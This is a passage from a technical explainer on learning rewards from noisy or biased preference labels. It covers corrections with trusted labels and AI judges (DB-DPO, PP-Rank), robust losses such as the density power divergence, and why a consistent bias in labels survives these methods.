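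| Summaries | Favours longer text | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Favours text typical of its own model | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to fully trusted labels. The trusted labels came from other models, not people, and for summaries and dialogue the model that supplied them also judged the results. A different judge also preferred the corrected models, though for dialogue the gain of 1.6 percentage points was within sampling error. Xia and colleagues did not compare DB-DPO with a tempered version of the AI labels.

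On the summaries, DB-DPO with 10% trusted labels scored 73.4%, about the same as uncorrected training with 30%. A second method, DIPO, which estimates preference probabilities directly, was less reliable. With 30% trusted labels, its win rate under the second judge was 63.5%, compared with 68.8% for its uncorrected counterpart.

### Weights that depend on the judge's accuracy

DB-DPO corresponds to λ = 1. If the judge's answers correlate only weakly with the human ones, this adds noise and can make the estimate worse than using the human labels alone. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, choose λ from the data. Their method, PP-Rank, ranks language models by Bradley-Terry scores using human comparisons and an AI judge. It can give each pair of models its own λ, because the judge's accuracy may vary between pairs.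 PP-Rank also divides each human comparison's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair, so a platform can collect more comparisons between closely matched models without distorting the ranking.

PP-Rank sets the weights to minimise the variance of the scores. In simulations, the average weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. A weak relationship between the judge's predictions and the human answers lowers λ, and a constant bias can lower it too. The correction cancels the bias on average at any λ, so the bias doesn't shift the scores in the long run. But dividing by the probability of choosing a pair turns some of the bias into extra noise, which makes the scores less precise, especially for pairs that the platform rarely chooses. Unlike η, λ doesn't have to fall towards zero as a biased judge supplies more answers.

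In large samples, the total variance of the PP-Rank scores is never higher than with human comparisons alone. Sargent and colleagues tested the method on ten language models, using 10,000 comparisons and another 30,000 prompts assessed only by the judge. A reward model stood in for the human raters, and all pairs shared one λ. For at least one of the 45 differences between models, the 90% interval based on the judge alone almost never contained the true value. PP-Rank's intervals contained the true value at least 87% of the time for every difference. Its squared error was 30% to 36% lower than with human comparisons alone, depending on how the platform chose pairs. Achieving a 36% reduction without the judge would take about 55% more human comparisons.

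The savings depend heavily on the judge's quality. In a simulation with four models, Sargent and colleagues used the judge to reduce the number of expensive comparisons without losing precision. A perfect judge cut the cost by 53%, an equal blend of a perfect and an uninformative judge by 14%, and an uninformative judge by 0.2%. They also prove that human comparisons can't be phased out. As long as people's answers are partly random, a pair's win rate can't be estimated with the usual precision if the chance of asking people about that pair falls to zero.

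A reward learner can use the same method if the trusted source can answer some of the suspect source's questions. For a random sample of her recorded meals, Alice could say which dish she would have preferred. If she never answers a question that involves price, the learner cannot correct what her meals imply about price.

### Changing the loss

When bad data consist of scattered errors, such as a mistaken click or a meal recorded under the wrong name, the learner can replace the log-likelihood with a loss that limits the influence of improbable observations. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) present this in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* as an alternative to tempering, which discounts good and bad observations equally.

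A common choice is the loss based on the density power divergence. For a choice c from a set of options, it is

ℓ(c, w) = −[(κ + 1)/κ] · P(c | w)^κ + Σ P(c′ | w)^(1+κ),

where κ is a positive number that the designer sets. *β-Cores* (2020) uses this loss in the generalized-Bayes formula to get a posterior. Statisticians also call the divergence the β-divergence, but that β has nothing to do with a person's rationality. As κ approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary log loss plus a constant.

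In the gradient of the loss with respect to w, each observation's usual contribution is multiplied by P(c | w)^κ, up to a constant factor. The second term of the loss doesn't depend on the observed choice, and it keeps the estimate consistent when the model is correct.

| Probability of the answer under the model | Multiplier with power η = 0.5 | Multiplier with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
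| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

*Foundations of Bayesian Learning from Synthetic Data* (2020) describes how an observation's influence rises and then falls as the observation becomes more surprising. *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation* (2025) gives the form of the loss for models with two outcomes, including logistic regression, so that form also applies to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

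The loss is harder to use with demonstrations. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) warns of possible problems when observations have many dimensions. If a demonstration consists of 50 actions, each with a probability of 0.5, its total probability is about 10⁻¹⁵, and at κ = 0.5 the multiplier is about 3 in 100 million. The learner would ignore even an ordinary demonstration, so the designer should apply the loss to each action separately.

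Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, used this divergence to train language models on comparisons. They prove that as the right answer becomes more obvious, the influence of a wrong label approaches a constant above zero under ordinary DPO, but approaches zero under their loss. In a test with 40% of the labels reversed, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63% with their loss and 58% with DPO. They also used the trained model to find suspicious labels in a public Anthropic data set. They estimated that about a quarter of the labels were wrong, and removing the suspicious ones improved every training method they tried.

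This approach needs no trusted source, but it assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong and that the wrong ones are very unlikely under the correct model. It therefore works best when mistakes are scattered and obvious.

### Why a consistent bias survives

Alice's meals break both assumptions. She eats cake on 80% of days, so under a reward that favours cake, the surprising days are the few when she eats toast.

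Adding her statements doesn't help if the learner uses the same β and the same loss for everything. The combined data from her statements and a year of meals still favour toast only 23% of the time, and the model can reproduce this share exactly. The density power divergence, like the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is lowest when the model matches the data, so the best-fitting reward is the same for every κ. The learner serves cake, as it does under the full posterior.

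Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show the same limit in experiments. Their method gives each comparison a reliability q between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability of p, the method replaces p with

q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p).

The learner accepts the answer at q = 1, ignores it at q = 1/2, and reverses it at q = 0. A penalty keeps q at 1 unless the fitted model clearly contradicts the answer.

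When Luo and colleagues reversed only answers to easy questions, the method flagged 95% of the reversed answers and less than 1% of the correct ones. Reversed answers to close questions are harder to detect, because even a learner that knew the true reward could not reliably tell them from honest ones. If reversed and honest answers are equally common and the options differ by one unit of reward, that learner would misclassify at least 27% of answers.

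They then made the reversals depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as temptation depends on sugar. Averaged over reversal rates from 10% to 40%, DPO's learned reward pointed about 34 degrees away from the true one, compared with 9 degrees when all the labels were correct. None of the six robust methods they tested, including their own, reduced the error by more than about 1.5 degrees. Two of them correct for a single overall reversal rate, so they treat every answer alike and can't identify the wrong ones. The other four look for answers that contradict the fitted model, but a consistent bias shifts the model itself, so many of the reversed answers agree with it and look reliable.
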